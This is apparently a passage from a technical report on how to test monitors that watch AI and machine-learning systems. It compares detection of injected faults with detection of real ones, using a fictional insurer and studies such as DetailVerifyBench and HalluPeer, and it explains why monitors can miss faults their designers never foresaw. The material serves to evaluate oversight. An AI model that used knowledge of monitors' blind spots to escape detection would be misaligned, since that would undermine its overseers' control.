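The real bugs had also survived years of earlier testing, which had presumably removed the easy ones. The invented insurer's undiscovered errors have likewise survived its existing checks, so they are probably harder to find than the average error its system makes.

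### Comparisons for AI faults

In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) compared mutants with 86 real faults in programs that train neural networks. They left out faults that crash the program, which makes the results more relevant to silent failures. For each real fault, they took the corrected version and created mutants by altering either the training data and code or the trained network. They then recorded which test inputs each faulty network got wrong and the correct one got right.

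Two figures measure how closely a mutant matches a real fault. *Coupling strength* is the chance that an input that exposes the mutant also exposes the real fault. *Overlap* is the number of inputs that expose both, divided by the number that expose at least one. Suppose 30 inputs expose the mutant, 80 expose the real fault, and 18 expose both. The coupling strength is 18/30, or 0.6, and the overlap is 18/92, or about 0.2. Most inputs that expose the mutant also expose the real fault, but a test using the mutant would miss 62 of the 80 inputs that expose the real fault.

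Those invented numbers are close to the better results in the study. The best ways of altering the training process had a median coupling strength of about 0.6, and the median overlap ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25. Altering the finished network takes far less computation but was less realistic on both measures. Both approaches were worst at imitating faults in the data, such as missing values and duplicates. This matters for the insurer because its changed form is a data fault, though one that arises after training.

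Language and image models provide a more direct comparison, because researchers can test the same detector on both real and inserted errors. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can mark the wrong words in long descriptions of images. In one version, the errors were real mistakes that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had made and human annotators had corrected. In the other, a language model inserted errors into the corrected descriptions. To make these hard to find, the researchers removed any that another model could spot from the text alone.

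The inserted errors were still much easier to find. On a combined score for finding the wrong words without marking correct ones, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.64 on inserted errors and 0.10 on real ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07.

The two versions contained different mixes of errors. For example, the real set had only one mistake about the camera angle or shot, while the inserted set had 92. But the gap remains even among errors of the same type.

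| Share of wrong words found | Gemini 3 Pro, inserted | Gemini 3 Pro, real | GPT-5.4, inserted | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread text | 88% | 40% | 86% | 26% |
| Colour | 72% | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Number of objects | 55% | 12% | 63% | 13% |
| Position | 63% | 9% | 56% | 12% |

Part of the gap may come from how the errors were marked. The program marks exactly the words it changed, while a human correction can replace a whole phrase. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) shows that the same answer from a detector can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether annotators mark characters, words or sentences. The gap may also arise because an inserted error changes a detail the describing model got right, whereas a real error often occurs because part of the image is hard to read, and a detector given the same image may make the same mistake.

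A model can recognise planted errors more often than its own, even when the two look identical. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to notice errors planted in multiplication and Sudoku. For Google's Gemma 3, the program that planted the multiplication errors could reproduce 99 per cent of a sample of the model's real ones, digit for digit. After training, Gemma recognised 83 per cent of planted errors and 20 per cent of real ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that context matters, because the planted errors fell at random, while a model makes its own at the points where it is prone to them. The experiment tested training for self-correction, so it is only indirect evidence about monitors. One of the other models also still recognised 78 per cent of its real multiplication errors.

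*HalluPeer* (2026) reports a better result. It trained a detector on false statements that a language model had inserted into scientific peer reviews, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 false statements. The detector caught all 20, but its false-positive rate was 22.1 per cent. If that rate is per review, it would mean about 250 false alarms, or more than 12 for each real error. With only 20 errors in the test, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

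Researchers in other fields have raised similar doubts. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) cites an argument by Guerreiro and colleagues that artificial translation errors differ fundamentally from those that translation systems make. *OptArgus* (2026), which looks for mistakes in mathematical models written by AI, added a test set of naturally occurring errors because several of these can interact in one document, unlike the single clean errors that researchers insert. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) points out that an overall detection score can hide how much harder self-consistent errors are to detect, which is a further concern for confidently wrong outputs.

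These results suggest that the invented insurer's "half as easy" scenario is not especially pessimistic. In the image descriptions, real colour errors were about a seventh to a tenth as easy to find as inserted ones. The ratio for insurance claims could be quite different, and nobody can look it up. Operators will still need artificial errors because, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out, natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label.

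### When one idea produces both the monitor and the test

The insurer's team wrote a hypothesis about the changed form, used it to build an alarm based on contested decisions, and then tested the alarm by adding contested decisions to a log. This test is circular because the team added the same contests that its hypothesis predicts. If customers don't object, the alarm will still pass the test but miss a real fault. Ye and Lin's datasheet rules are an extreme case, as they caught every fault that withheld the commands they check for.

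Circularity also hides faults that nobody thought of. In the hospital studies, teams had foreseen roughly 60 per cent of the incidents that staff reported. If the insurer's list covers 60 per cent of its real faults and its monitors catch 85 per cent of those, the test gives a detection rate of 85 per cent. The true rate is 51 per cent (0.60 × 85) if the monitors catch none of the unlisted faults, and 59 per cent if they catch a fifth of them.

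A more sophisticated injection method doesn't necessarily help. Bundt and colleagues considered using more powerful analysis to place bugs deeper in a program. But the fuzzers being tested use some of the same methods, so how hard the bugs are to find would depend on the fuzzers' own abilities.

### Four remedies

The insurer could have someone else design the errors, but this works only if that person has different ideas. *HalluPeer* tested its detectors on errors inserted by two language models not used in training, and scores on the basic task of spotting false statements shifted by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. This is good evidence that the detectors had not just learned one model's style. But all the models worked from the same list of error types, so the test could not reveal a type missing from the list. The insurer should therefore give an outsider a description of the system and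 the harm it could do, but withhold its own hypotheses and alarm rules. A repair-shop owner, for example, would probably think of faults that neither the engineers nor the claims handlers had considered.

Withholding some types of fault from the people who build the monitors is a stricter test. If the insurer has 12 hypotheses, an organiser can set four aside, let the team build monitors for the other eight, and then inject the four. The organiser has to withhold whole types, because a random selection of individual errors would include types the team had already seen, and the test would be little harder than before. Four types is a small sample, so monitors that miss half of all new types would still catch all four one time in 16. The insurer can also use each type only once, because it is no longer new to the team after they adjust a monitor in response to the result.

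Past incidents avoid the problem of realism because they happened. The insurer can run its current monitors on the records from an old fault, using only the data available on each day, and see when the alarm would have sounded. It should leave out any incident that inspired one of the monitors. But the insurer can only test on incidents that somebody discovered, so the test favours the methods that discovered them. Bundt and colleagues raise the same objection to testing fuzzers on known bugs. Old faults can also be hard to recreate. Ahmed and colleagues cite one study in which only about 3 per cent of online reports of deep-learning faults were reproducible, and another in which researchers reproduced only 52 per cent of the faults in curated collections.

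The most informative remedy, and the slowest, is to keep a list of every real fault, however it comes to light, and compare the share the monitors caught with the share they caught in tests. Suppose that after two years the insurer knows of 12 real faults, six of which the monitors flagged before anyone noticed them. In tests, the monitors caught 51 of 60 injected faults, or 85 per cent. If real and injected faults were equally easy to catch, a result this far below the test rate would occur by chance only about one time in 70. The insurer should then stop quoting 85 per cent, because its best estimate for real faults is 50 per cent, with an interval from about 25 to 75 per cent.

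Even that estimate is probably too high, because the list of 12 leaves out faults that nobody found. Random audits can find faults that no monitor was built to catch. The insurer should also examine the six missed faults individually, in case most are of one kind.

### How much testing monitors receive

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026) reviews 94 sources for evidence that monitoring works in live systems. The sources include 37 academic works and 57 pieces of "gray literature", such as vendors' websites and blogs. Of the 94 sources, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool.

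| Kind of evaluation | Academic sources | Gray literature | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline data or controlled study | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| All | 24 | 54 | 78 |

The 45 unevaluated sources are mostly websites for monitoring tools, which are unlikely to report careful experiments. Some of these tools may work well, and their makers may have tested them privately, but a buyer can't tell from the published material. One vendor claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, but that isn't evidence that the product detects wrong behaviour. The lack of published evidence is worst for generative AI, where 46 of the 50 sources are gray literature.

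The nine live evaluations are also weaker evidence than they might seem. Across the whole review, many evaluations measured the system's speed or the monitored model's accuracy. Naveed and colleagues distinguish these measures from a detection rate, which measures the monitor directly, and treat an improvement in the model after an alarm as indirect evidence about the monitor.

They are particularly concerned about *proxy signals*, measurements that stand in for the right answers when those are late or missing. These include shifts in the input data, and scores from a language model that grades outputs. Fifteen sources describe the lack of right answers as a problem and eight offer ways around it, but how far to trust the proxies remains an open question. Only two sources monitor changes in the relation between inputs and right answers, the kind of change that the insurer's new form caused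 in its extracted data.

Naveed and colleagues recommend checking proxies against the truth whenever it becomes available. An operator would sample both cases that the proxy flagged and cases that it didn't, then compare them with later outcomes, expert reviews or incident reports. The unflagged cases are needed to find what the proxy misses. Naveed and colleagues also want fault injection to be central to testing monitors, with tests that combine faults in several parts of a system.

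Where no feedback exists, they suggest comparing several proxies with one another, which is a much weaker check. On the changed form, the insurer's confidence scores, a repeated reading of the same data and the count of missing inputs would all indicate that nothing was wrong.
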